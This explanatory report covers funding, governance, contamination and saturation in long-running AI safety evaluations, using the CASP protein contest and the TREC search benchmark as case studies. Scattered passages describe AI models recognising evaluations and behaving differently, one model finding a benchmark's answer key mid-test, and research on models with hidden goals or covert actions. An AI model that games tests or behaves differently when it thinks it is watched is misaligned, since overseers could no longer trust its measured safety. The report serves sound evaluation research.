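# Keeping Independent AI Safety Evaluations Running for Decades: Funding, Governance and Secret Test Sets

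## What a long-running safety evaluation has to withstand

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or is inclined to. To measure a capability, a tester may ask a language model the questions that somebody building a biological weapon would need answered. To measure a propensity, the tester may set the model to work in a simulated office and watch whether it hides its mistakes from a supervisor. Outside testers who get non-public information from developers concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Companies and governments rely partly on evaluation results when they decide whether to release a model, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

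Many of these tests are benchmarks, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or items, with a scoring rule. An evaluation programme is a body that runs a test repeatedly under fixed rules, so it has staff, a budget and a way to access the systems it tests.

An evaluation programme can last for decades, as some in neighbouring fields have since the early 1990s, but an AI benchmark cannot last nearly as long. Esposito and Zhang (2026) note in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that AI systems passed human scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within eighteen months of its release. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems now improve significantly from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft and pass, so a law that names a particular benchmark may take effect after the benchmark has stopped measuring anything. The same group had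 trouble keeping its own annual report current, and in October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had started to publish updates between editions.

A programme can keep going by regularly replacing its test items or tasks with new ones. This is a permanent cost, but funders mostly do not provide permanent funding for it. When Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, invited proposals for better tests of dangerous capabilities in early 2025, it expected to give between $0.2 million and $5 million over six months to two years. A grant of that length pays for a benchmark, but later versions need other funding.

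### Why developers pay too little

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. A stable climate is the standard example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety in general. They argue that a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but shares the benefit with everyone, so each company has a reason to free-ride, or wait for the others to spend.

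Once a safety result is published, regulators, customers and rival companies can all read it, most of them without paying for it. Esposito and Zhang use a simple model to show why this leads producers to underinvest. Let V be the value to society of a valid test, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of that value which the producer can capture. Society does best if investment continues until one more dollar adds only one dollar to V. The producer captures only α times V, so it stops earlier. If α is one tenth, it stops when another dollar would still add ten dollars to V.

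The model assumes that α is below 1 but does not measure it. α is clearly above zero, because developers do test their own systems. Company staff interviewed for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) named regulation and reducing their own risk as motives. But the same study found that developers' reporting on environmental effects, privacy and labour scored near zero, which is roughly what one would expect if companies test for harms that could also hurt them and neglect harms that fall on others.

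One objection to calling a safety evaluation a public good is that an evaluator can keep its test secret and charge developers to take it, which makes the test excludable even if the published result is not. Those fees would solve the funding problem, but the evaluator would then be paid by the companies it tests. Developers are the customers most willing to pay for a safety test, but their money also does it the most harm. In Esposito and Zhang's model, developers also gain by steering a test towards items on which their own systems do well, and they gain more when the score has greater consequences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that trustworthy risk assessments benefit from a lack of commercial and contractual ties to developers.

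### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a system is trained or tuned on test items or close copies of them, which inflates its score. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train language models on text from the web, and that text can include published benchmarks.

Test items that leak into a system's training data inflate its score by f × (q − p), where f is the leaked share, q the accuracy on leaked items and p the true accuracy. For example, a system might get 60% of a 1,000-item benchmark right if it had never seen any of the items. If a fifth of them have leaked and it answers those at 95%, it gets 190 of the 200 leaked items and 480 of the other 800 right. Its reported score is then 67%, which is seven points too high.

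If leaked items raised this system's score from 60% to 67%, it would rank above a rival that had not seen them and whose true accuracy is 65%. A bigger test would not correct the inflated score. If a fifth of 100,000 items had leaked, the score would still be 67%, but with a much narrower error bar that would make it look more reliable.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) ranks leakage and contamination as the most important and most difficult problem in evaluating generative AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators keep the questions or the answers private. The strict version is a sequestered test set, which the evaluator holds and never gives to the developers. NIST (2026), the US standards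 agency, has just launched a voluntary programme of this kind, in which it runs AI models on blind data inside its own closed environment.

Sequestering test items does not fully protect an evaluation. Developers who are allowed to submit many times can tune a system to the hidden items by watching its scores, a problem that arose in the ImageNet challenge. A system with internet access can also look for the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a case in which a model guessed that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, and found the answer key.

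### Saturation

Saturation is the state in which the best systems score so alike or so high that a test no longer tells them apart. Suppose one system scores 96% and another 97% on a benchmark of 300 items. The gap is three items, 291 right answers against 288. If one treats the items as random draws from all the items the testers might have written, the standard error of the gap, meaning its typical size from luck alone, is

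√(0.96 × 0.04 / 300 + 0.97 × 0.03 / 300) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 points. The one-point gap is smaller than its own standard error. This calculation treats the two scores as independent, and since both systems answered the same items, a comparison item by item can be sharper. It does not rescue the ranking. In the most favourable case the better system gets right everything the other does plus three more items, and three tosses of a fair coin come out all the same way a quarter of the time. To make a one-point gap stand out at the usual 95% level by the formula above, the testers would need about 2,600 items.

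*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across sixty text-based benchmarks for language models, drawn largely from developers' release reports and heavily cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when it has lost "reliable discriminative power among top-performing models" and its top scores are approaching the highest level it seems to allow. To calculate their saturation index, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best systems by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then compute exp(−R²). The result is near 1 when the top five are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are clearly separated. Of the sixty benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7,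 which counts as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

The figure of 29 is less certain than it looks. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues computed the standard error from the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, which makes every test look noisier. If 97% and 96% were the first and fifth scores on the 300-item benchmark above, their index would be 0.97, "very high". With the plain number of items it would be 0.64, "moderate". When they tried this alternative, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same grade on their five-grade scale, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling. A benchmark on which the top five systems all scored 30% would therefore count as saturated, though the task is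 probably still too hard for them. So the study is better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of the exact share that are saturated.

Age and small size are the factors most consistently associated with saturation. The trend with age alone is weak, though. Of benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate among newer benchmarks is worrying for anyone planning a programme, since it means a new benchmark has a fair chance of being saturated within two years. Private test sets gave no visible protection, though only four of the sixty were private, too few to settle much. This is unsurprising, because hiding the items stops a system from memorising them but doesn't stop systems from getting better. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, periodic refreshes,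 and having a benchmark's makers write rules at the start for revising or retiring it.

Renewing the test items addresses both problems, but it probably gets more expensive over time. In Esposito and Zhang's model, an item is most informative when its difficulty is near the limit of what the best systems can do, and it becomes less informative as systems pass it or as it leaks. Each replacement has to be harder than the last, so fewer people can write it. Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, where the hardest quarter of tasks carried a pay premium about 28 percentage points above the easiest. This shows that hard items are expensive, but not yet how quickly the cost rises as AI improves.

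### What is harder about safety

A safety test often has to show that something does not happen, but a clean record only limits how often it could happen. If a system misbehaves with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero failures in n runs therefore bounds the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs the true rate could still be 1%, which would mean 100,000 bad conversations a day for a system that handles ten million. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs, all of which have to resemble real use. A test on which every system records zero failures is also saturated, meaning it cannot show which system is safest.

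Contamination of a safety test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model that has trained on the questions in a weapons-knowledge test will look more dangerous, while one that has learned to refuse exactly the harmful requests in a refusal test will look safer.

The test itself can also do harm. A good item about making a pathogen, together with its model answer, teaches the reader a little about how to make one. Blomquist and colleagues describe the general tension between sharing advances in safety and limiting the spread of risky capabilities. Makers of ordinary benchmarks can publish their old items once they have replaced them, and outsiders can then check the quality of the work. The most dangerous items may never be safe to publish, which makes the trade-off between secrecy and openness that all secret benchmarks face considerably worse.

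The last difficulty is that an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, a problem with no real counterpart in testing a search engine or a bridge. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it thinks somebody is checking, or badly because it has noticed that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Recognition is common enough to matter. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that in one alignment evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, the model voiced awareness of the test in roughly 9% of transcripts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was testing seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

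It is not settled how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) collects results on both sides. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing a model's written reasoning about the test changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues, working with open-weight reasoning models, found at most small effects on the answers. These findings may well be compatible, since the models and behaviours differ, and since a model may notice more about a test than it writes down. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators that a model may be aware of a test even if it doesn't mention it.

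In the same collection, Deckenbach and colleagues found that knowledge about evaluations, picked up in training, may make models act more safely even when they never mention a test. A programme that runs for years under fixed rules and publishes its methods, as it should, presumably adds to that knowledge every year, and new test items in the old format would not remove it.

### Four questions for any programme

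How a programme copes with all this depends on arrangements that one can look up, and four questions cover most of them. The same questions apply to a protein-prediction contest from the 1990s and a secret AI benchmark today. The older programmes are useful to study because they have existed long enough for problems to appear.

A sponsor is an agency, company or foundation that pays for a test. Sponsors often influence what the test measures, and they can lose interest in it.

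The governance concern here is independence, meaning an evaluator's ability to choose, run, publish and continue its tests without the consent of its funders or those it tests. An evaluator may be largely free to choose its tests but have very little freedom to continue them.

Evaluators may keep the test items, the correct answers or the whole testing environment secret, for a few months or permanently.

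To renew the test, somebody has to find new items that are hard enough, pay for them, and decide how to compare this year's scores with last year's when the items have changed.

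## CASP: protein structure prediction on structures not yet published

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested computer methods for predicting the shapes of proteins every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can quite easily read the order of the amino acids, known as the sequence, from a gene. Finding the structure by experiment can take years, as Chen explains in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*.

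CASP has had little trouble with contamination, and it coped well when its main task became too easy in 2020. In 2025 it nearly lost its staff over a grant of about $640,000 a year.

### How a round works

CASP contestants submit their predictions of protein structures before anyone has published those structures. *Some of the most interesting CASP11 targets* (2016) credits this blind prediction for the contest's reputation as an unbiased test. Blind prediction depends on a supply of proteins, called targets, whose structures a laboratory has just solved or is about to solve.

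Laboratories normally deposit solved structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. For CASP17, the 2026 round, the organisers asked them to offer structures they could keep secret for at least four weeks. CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* rule out preprints, conference abstracts and pictures on a web page until the prediction period has closed. A laboratory can also tick a box when it deposits a structure to have the Protein Data Bank withhold the entry for eight weeks. In return, CASP invites the laboratories to co-author papers in a special journal issue.

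The organisers then publish the sequence, and the contestants try to compute the structure. CASP (2026) scheduled the first sequences for the week of 27 April and the last for 31 July. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, fully automatic programs, called servers, usually have 72 hours to respond. Human teams usually have two weeks and may combine software with their own judgement. A team can submit up to five models of each structure.

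Some targets are complexes, in which several chains bind to each other. Until 2024, CASP told contestants how many copies of each chain a complex contained, which researchers often don't know in real work. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* describes how the organisers now release the sequences alone first, then again later with the number of copies.

Laboratories had to hand over the experimental structures by 1 September 2026. Independent assessors then compared them with the predictions. CASP bars assessors from competing in the part of the contest they judge, and contestants may not contact them directly. The assessors can introduce new measures, but where possible CASP also applies the previous round's measures, so readers can see what difference the change made. Contestants who want to speak at the conference must describe their methods in a public abstract.

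CASP publishes no scores until the round is over, so teams cannot tune their methods by repeated submission, the problem described in section 1. CASP's *Registration Instructions* generally allow a person to join one human team and one server team, and anyone who wants more entries has to justify them. Without this limit, a laboratory could enter twenty variants of one method and advertise whichever scored best by chance.

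### Answers that somebody else pays for

Most benchmark items need an author who knows the answer. In CASP, contestants predict protein structures that laboratories are already working to determine for their own reasons. Contestants cannot have trained on these structures, because nobody has published them yet. After the round ends, later systems can train on them without harming the test, because the next round uses different structures.

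CASP gets its targets for free, but the laboratories that produce them are expensive to fund. In the early rounds the organisers canvassed laboratories one at a time, and they lost some targets because the experiments weren't finished. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* reports that by 2006 most targets came from large centres that solved structures in bulk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded some of the biggest contributors, so it was helping to pay for the test's questions. That NIH programme had ended by the 2016 round, but laboratories kept providing targets. In 2024, CASP assessed 101 targets from 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries. Over the first sixteen rounds it obtained 1,300 targets, or about 80 a round.

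If a structure comes out early, the organisers cancel the target. On 4 June 2026 they released a complex of RNA and protein from a common-cold virus as a target, then withdrew it the next day because another group had published a structure. The laboratory that offered the target may have fully kept to its agreement with CASP. In 2018 the organisers cancelled eight of 75 targets, some because of early release and some because the structure wasn't ready, according to *Target highlights in CASP13*. *Protein target highlights in CASP15* attributes all five cancellations among the 98 targets in 2022 to unfinished structures.

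Leaks were a particular problem in 2004. For the next round, the Protein Data Bank agreed to hold structures from the largest contributors for three weeks, and there were very few leaks. The organisers also ran an automatic check for newly released structures, described in *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities*.

Some leaks presumably go unnoticed, since a contestant might hear about a structure from a colleague. Such leaks would probably have little effect on scores. By the formula in section 1, if one target in a hundred leaks and a contestant scores 95 on it instead of 60, the contestant's average rises by 0.35 points. The advantage also ends with the round.

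Blind prediction is a weaker test when the unpublished structure resembles a known one. Proteins with a common ancestor tend to have similar shapes, so a method can do well by adapting the structure of a known relative. In their overview of the 2024 round, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) raise this problem with the tests on drug-like molecules. Most of those targets were well-studied proteins, and the archive already held related structures that probably helped. They cite another study in which performance fell dramatically on new kinds of complex. A blind test can therefore overstate how well a method handles unfamiliar cases, even if nobody has cheated.

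### Scores from 1994 to 2024

CASP's best-known score is GDT-TS, the Global Distance Test total score. University of Virginia's *CASP Competitions* describes it as the percentage of a protein's alpha-carbons that lie within a threshold distance of their true positions. There is one alpha-carbon in each amino acid, so together they trace the path of the chain. The full score averages four thresholds, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre:

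GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of their real positions when a program overlays the predicted structure on the real one to fit as closely as possible, and the other terms work the same way. Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids, and the prediction places 100 of them within 1 ångström, 150 within 2, 180 within 4 and 194 within 8. The percentages are 50, 75, 90 and 97, so the score is their average, 78. Because the thresholds vary, a prediction with roughly the right shape gets some credit and a precise one gets more. According to Chen, a score in the 20s or 30s means the prediction looks nothing like the real structure.

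In 1994, predictions for the hardest proteins were close to random. Kryshtafovych and colleagues recall that assessors of the early rounds mainly asked whether the methods were useful at all. Chen reports that typical scores before 2020 ranged from the 30s to the 50s. The contest was still useful then because it showed which fashionable ideas didn't work. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Chen that without such clear failures the field would have stayed with some of those ideas for years.

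In 2020 Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a system of neural networks trained on the Protein Data Bank. The median of the best scores on each target rose above 90. The median rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. In 2024 the assessors divided the single proteins into 54 units, and the best prediction scored at least 90 on 33 of them. Of the 21 that fell short, 18 came from proteins of 500 or more amino acids. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that contestants predicted the overall fold of every target correctly.

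Errors in the experimental structures used as answers probably explain why scores stopped rising. Experiments have limited precision, so even a perfect prediction would differ slightly from the measured structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that for most single proteins the agreement is already about as close as it can get. In 2024 an assessor used the predictions to suggest corrections to three experimental structures. CASP is in a much better position than most AI benchmarks because it can compare the remaining disagreement with the known experimental error, and so tell whether a task is solved or all the leading systems are stuck on it.

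The other categories were far from solved. For complexes, CASP scores from 0 to 1 how well a prediction identifies which parts of the chains touch. The median of the best scores was about 0.8 in 2024, after a huge rise in 2022. But *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially difficult. For RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, neural networks were no better than older methods, and both did very badly when there was no known structure of a related molecule to copy.

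How well the predictions for drug-like molecules did depends heavily on how much error one accepts. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran for comparison, beat every contestant, with a median error just over 1 ångström. Specialists accept errors of up to 2.5 ångströms, and by that standard it usually succeeded. Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would want an error of about 1 ångström, which only around half of the predictions achieved. Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were worse. Their rank correlation with experiment (Kendall's tau) was 0.42, which means that, ignoring ties, the method ordered about 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

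### What CASP did about saturation

The organisers responded by focusing CASP17 on immune complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, proteins that switch between several shapes, and proteins that are unusually large or have few known relatives. They also stopped asking outside programs to estimate the accuracy of single-protein models, since the estimates that came with the models were already reliable. They advised laboratories that a structure is probably too easy for CASP if AlphaFold 3 can produce a good model of it.

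The narrower focus keeps the test difficult, but the organisers acknowledge that it also makes a good set of targets harder to obtain. To renew the test, they have to find difficult structures among those that laboratories happen to be studying, because they cannot order new ones.

New categories also make it hard to compare one round with another. A 60 on this year's immune complexes is not worse than a 90 on the single proteins of 2020. Running the same old program in every round partly solves this. If an unchanged copy of AlphaFold 2 scores lower than it did two years ago, the targets have become harder, and the organisers can judge newer methods by how far they beat it. In 2024 they ran servers based on both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 alongside the contestants. An AI evaluator could likewise keep an old model and retest it each year.

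The advice to laboratories makes AlphaFold 3 a poor baseline. If people choose targets because AlphaFold 3 fails on them, its score will fall even when the targets are no harder for other systems, and a rival that makes different mistakes will look better than it is. Evaluators who select questions that a current AI model gets wrong create the same bias. They could reduce it by choosing some questions without looking at any system's results.

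### The grant and the gift

The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of NIH, paid for CASP's centre at the University of California, Davis. NIH's public grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists $638,990 for fiscal year 2024. The money covered registration, handling targets, collecting predictions, numerical analysis and software. NIH had added $297,890 in 2022 for work on accuracy after AlphaFold 2, according to its *Prospective analysis to determine model accuracy performance and boundaries* (2022).

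At the 2024 rate, a two-year round cost about $1.28 million, or roughly $12,700 per target assessed. This is very cheap for a test that tracked a field for three decades. The cost is low because others pay for the experiments and the contestants' computing.

The grant started in June 2012, and its project period ended on 31 May 2025. *Science* and *STAT* reported that the centre's two staff members received layoff notices and that Google DeepMind made a one-time gift. CASP had lasted more than thirty years and its results had contributed to a Nobel Prize, but neither fact guaranteed that its staff would be paid. NIGMS's *More Than 25 Years of Competition and Collaboration* (2021) had praised the contest's rigour and listed other contests that it had inspired. D3R, a contest in a neighbouring area that tested predictions for drug-like molecules, is no longer active, and CASP has taken up part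 of its subject.

CASP17 went ahead, with predictions closing by 11 September 2026 and a conference in Rome from 30 November. It is unclear how much of the round DeepMind's gift paid for, or whether NIH has renewed its support. The footer of CASP's website still names NIGMS as its sponsor, but that line may be left over from the old grant.

DeepMind's gift creates a conflict of interest. The company built the system that won in 2020, and most of the successful methods in 2024 used some version of it. CASP's scientific advisory board includes John Jumper, who co-created AlphaFold 2 and whom CASP lists under Google DeepMind. That affiliation may be out of date, since Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that in June 2026 he announced he was leaving for Anthropic. The board also includes David Baker of the University of Washington,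 whose group develops rival methods.

A donor would find it hard to change CASP's scores. Dozens of laboratories supply the answers, and many of them need not send the organisers a structure until predictions have closed. The assessors work at other institutions, and CASP publishes both the predictions and the numerical results, so rivals can check them. A donor might have more influence over the choice of categories. DeepMind launched a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, which could benefit from a contest on drug-like molecules. But CASP was already testing those before the grant ended, and its preference for targets that AlphaFold 3 fails to predict is unlikely to benefit DeepMind.

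The early results give no sign of favouritism either. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, credits a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin with several first places, including for single proteins and immune complexes. The report's information came from the Tianjin centre. A rival's victory is only weak evidence that a contest is fair, because a donor that had bought the result would presumably have wanted a different winner.

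The more serious risk is that the donor won't pay again. In August 2026 Scientific American reported that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. Moult was not surprised, because from the company's point of view "they did it. What's the next mission?" DeepMind now has less reason to influence CASP or to fund it than it had in 2020. By the definition in section 1, CASP is largely independent in how it chooses, runs and publishes its tests, but it cannot continue them without a funder's consent.

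CASP's safeguards would not make the same gift as harmless in AI safety, because a company that does badly at CASP loses some prestige, while a bad safety result could delay a product worth billions.

### Safety questions with answers that arrive later

An AI safety evaluator could copy CASP most directly in software security. People who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately and wait, commonly for 90 days, before they publish. During that time the flaw, like a structure on hold at the Protein Data Bank, is known to some people but not yet public. An evaluator could collect such flaws, give an AI model the affected code but no internet access, and record whether it finds them. Outsiders could check every item after the flaws are repaired. The test would also tend to get harder without anyone rewriting it, since developers will use AI to find and fix the easy flaws first.

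Sending a developer a particular piece of code reveals that it probably contains a flaw, whereas the protein sequences CASP sends out reveal little about the structures. The evaluator would therefore need to run the model itself, or mix in plenty of code with no known flaws. It would also have to protect its collection of unrepaired flaws from theft by criminals.

An evaluator could similarly ask a model to predict the results of harmless, unpublished biology experiments, as an indirect measure of skills that could also help somebody make a weapon. In the Virtual Cell Challenge, which Chen describes, contestants already predict how cells react when researchers silence particular genes. Its organisers at the Arc Institute kept back the results for 100 genes for the final ranking, but they had to run and pay for the experiments themselves. An evaluator would also need evidence that models that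 predict harmless experiments well tend to have the dangerous skills.

Blind prediction could test the evaluators too. Before a company releases a model, evaluators could predict how often it will give dangerous help per million conversations, then compare that prediction with the company's records six months later. This would show whether safety tests predict anything about real use, which is arguably more important than another ranking of models. But the company controls the records, and it may change the model in the meantime. The prediction itself can also change the outcome, which does not happen with protein structures. If the evaluators predict serious harm, the company may fix the problem or cancel the release, and then nobody learns whether they were right.

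Questions about motives are even harder. No laboratory is about to publish whether a model would deceive its supervisors if it had a real opportunity, and for the worst outcomes, evaluators would learn the answer only when the disaster happened. Researchers can partly solve this problem by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking other teams to find it. They then know the right answer, but they have to build a new model for every question, much as the organisers of TREC, a yearly test of search engines, have to produce new questions by hand.

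## TREC: a yearly search-engine test run by a standards agency

The Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, has tested search systems every year since 1992. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs it and the Department of Defense co-sponsors it, according to NIST's *About TREC*. Contestants receive a large set of documents and some questions, and their systems return a ranked list of documents for each question. CASP gets its answers free from laboratories, but TREC needs people to read the documents and decide which are relevant. NIST has usually hired those people but can no longer promise to do so.

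### From a defence project to an open contest

Before TREC, researchers had only small test collections. A test collection is a set of documents, a set of questions, and a record of which documents are relevant to each question. The influential Cranfield collection of the 1960s held 1,400 abstracts from aerospace journals (Soboroff, *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*). By 1991, the largest collection in common use still had about 12,000 documents (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*).

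This made it hard to persuade companies to adopt new methods. In the late 1980s Gerard Salton, who had worked on automatic search since 1961, tried to get the commercial search service Dialog to use his techniques, but Dialog was reluctant because nobody had tested them on large collections.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted a large document collection for TIPSTER, its text-processing programme, and asked Donna Harman of NIST to build it. She finished the collection of about 750,000 documents in 1991 and proposed that DARPA release it to everyone and pay for a workshop where researchers could compare results. Language Log's *TREC* (2025) describes truckloads of magnetic tapes in incompatible formats and the work of getting legal rights to distribute their contents. Twenty-two groups took part in the first workshop. NIST estimates that search systems became about twice as effective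 over the first six years.

### How tracks begin and end

TREC consists of tracks, each with its own task, data and scoring. The 2025 round had ten tracks, including video search, product search and answering questions with citations. Seventy-three groups from 23 countries took part, as Soboroff and Awad (2026) report in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*.

A programme committee with members from government, industry and universities chooses the tracks. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) asked for proposals of up to four pages by 27 September 2026. Proposers had to say which documents they would use, who would judge the results, who would take part and what they expected to learn. Each track needs a volunteer to coordinate it. Existing tracks must reapply every year, and the committee generally has to end one to make room for another.

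Akhtar and colleagues recommended that a benchmark's makers decide at the start how they will retire it. TREC's tracks have to reapply every year, which serves much the same purpose, and the committee has retired even popular ones. The original "ad hoc" track, in which systems ran new queries on a fixed set of documents, attracted 41 groups in 1999, its last year. Most of the tracks that have ended ran for five years or fewer. But a useful track can also end because nobody volunteers to run it.

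NIST acknowledges that the choice of tracks depends partly on what sponsors and participants want. Sponsors have less room to influence the scores, because NIST publishes every submitted result under the contestant's name. NIST's *Call for Participation* for 2026 also forbids contestants from using the results in advertising, which helps keep the stakes low, as they are at CASP.

### Pooling

At one minute per document, an assessor would need about six years of full-time work to judge 750,000 documents for a single question. NIST therefore uses pooling, a method that Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975.

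Each group submits one or more runs and tells NIST which ones it would most like judged. A run is the set of ranked lists that a system produced for all the questions. NIST selects some runs from each group. For each question, it takes the top documents from every selected run, often the first 100, and merges them into a pool without duplicates. Human assessors judge whether each document in the pool is relevant. When NIST calculates scores, it treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

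Suppose eight documents in a collection are relevant to a question, and NIST pools the top five documents from each of two systems, A and B. A found three relevant documents and B found four, with two in common, so the assessors identify five of the eight. Precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, is 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B.

A year later, system C also returns five documents for this question. Two are among the five known relevant documents, and the other three are the relevant ones that A and B missed. C's true precision is 1.0, the best of the three systems. But nobody judged those three documents, so they count as wrong, and C gets the lowest score, 0.4.

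Soboroff and Awad describe Justin Zobel's test of whether this matters in practice. Zobel rescored each run that had contributed to a pool without the relevant documents that only that run had found, as if it had never taken part. In the 1996 ad hoc collection, contributing to the pool had raised a run's score by 0.5% on average and by 3.5% at most. The average was 2.2% in the 1994 collection, so a run that had not contributed would have lost little in either.

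Zobel's method may understate the problem for later systems. Groups often submit several similar runs, so removing the documents that only one run found still leaves those it shared with its near-copies. Systems from the same period also tend to work in similar ways, so a system built on a new principle could lose more.

Pooling also works less well as collections grow. In 2005 the pools were too shallow for the number of documents and filled up with one type, which biased the judgments against any system that ranked other types higher. NIST has since tried several better ways of choosing which documents to judge. Soboroff and Awad report that they all reduce the number of judgments but can favour the submitted systems, complicate the logistics, or both.

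The same assumption would be more dangerous in AI safety. If testers read only the transcripts that an automatic filter flags and count the rest as harmless, a model that misbehaves in a new way will look safer than it is. In search, the assumption makes an unfamiliar system look worse than it is, which gives its developers a reason to complain, but the developer of a model that looks too safe has no such reason.

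### New questions and an open archive

TREC keeps its questions secret only until the contest begins. In the schedule Rowe and colleagues describe, contestants received the documents around March and the questions in May or June, and usually had six to eight weeks to submit their results. They received the relevance judgments in October, and everyone else could download the questions and judgments the following February. The next round used new questions.

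Contestants run their own systems, so they can see the questions and adjust to them. TREC allows this but labels a run "manual" if a person helped form the queries. Nobody can leak the answers beforehand, because assessors judge the pooled documents only after contestants submit their runs. NIST's face recognition tests are stricter and never give developers the test data.

Because TREC publishes its old test material, researchers can also use it for work outside the contest, which a permanently secret test would not allow. Of the 93 US researchers in Rowe and colleagues' survey, 91 had used TREC's test collections, and 44 had used them for tasks that TREC never studied.

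New questions make it hard to compare one year's scores with the next year's. Buckley, Singhal and Mitra avoided this problem by running successive versions of search systems on the 1992 collection, and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. NIST's speech and translation evaluations instead used progress sets, which are kept secret and reused for several years.

Human judging is expensive. A typical track needs six contractors for two to four weeks, a total of 12 to 24 person-weeks, according to Soboroff (2024) in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. Most of NIST's assessors are retired intelligence analysts, who also write many of the questions.

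Generated answers take even more work to judge than lists of documents. To grade a system's report with citations, assessors first find relevant documents and list the facts a good report should contain. They then check whether each cited document supports the sentence that cites it, and match the supported sentences to that list. In one 2025 track, systems searched news in several languages, so assessors had to judge each topic in three of them. No single person could do this, and the assessors disagreed about what was relevant.

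These judgments are also much harder to reuse. When a new search engine returns a document from an old pool, a researcher can look up whether it is relevant, but when a new system writes a report, somebody has to judge the new text. Soboroff and Awad say that current methods do not create reusable test collections for generated text, so TREC's open archive helps least with the kind of system that many researchers now build.

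Language models may also have trained on old TREC questions and judgments, which makes the archive less trustworthy for testing new models between rounds.

In the Million LLM track, systems choose which language model should answer a question. NIST needed questions that models did not already answer well, so assessors rewrote each one until three current models all failed to answer it satisfactorily. This keeps the questions hard but biases the track against those three models, just as CASP's choice of targets biases that test against AlphaFold 3.

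### Was it worth the money?

NIST hired RTI International, a non-profit research institute, in 2008 to estimate TREC's costs and benefits since 1991. Rowe and colleagues received 404 responses to a web survey and used the 93 from people at US organisations, mostly universities.

TREC's data have no market price, so the survey asked researchers what TREC had been worth to their organisation. It offered each respondent a figure and asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much. If the respondent said yes, the next figure was higher, and if no, it was lower, until the answer changed. The first figure was

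(M + 0.5 × N × V) × X,

where M is a yearly membership fee for a data consortium, N the number of search researchers the respondent could speak for, V the yearly cost of employing one (about $146,000), and X the number of years the organisation had used TREC. For a company with ten such researchers and ten years of use, the first figure was about $7.3 million plus the fees.

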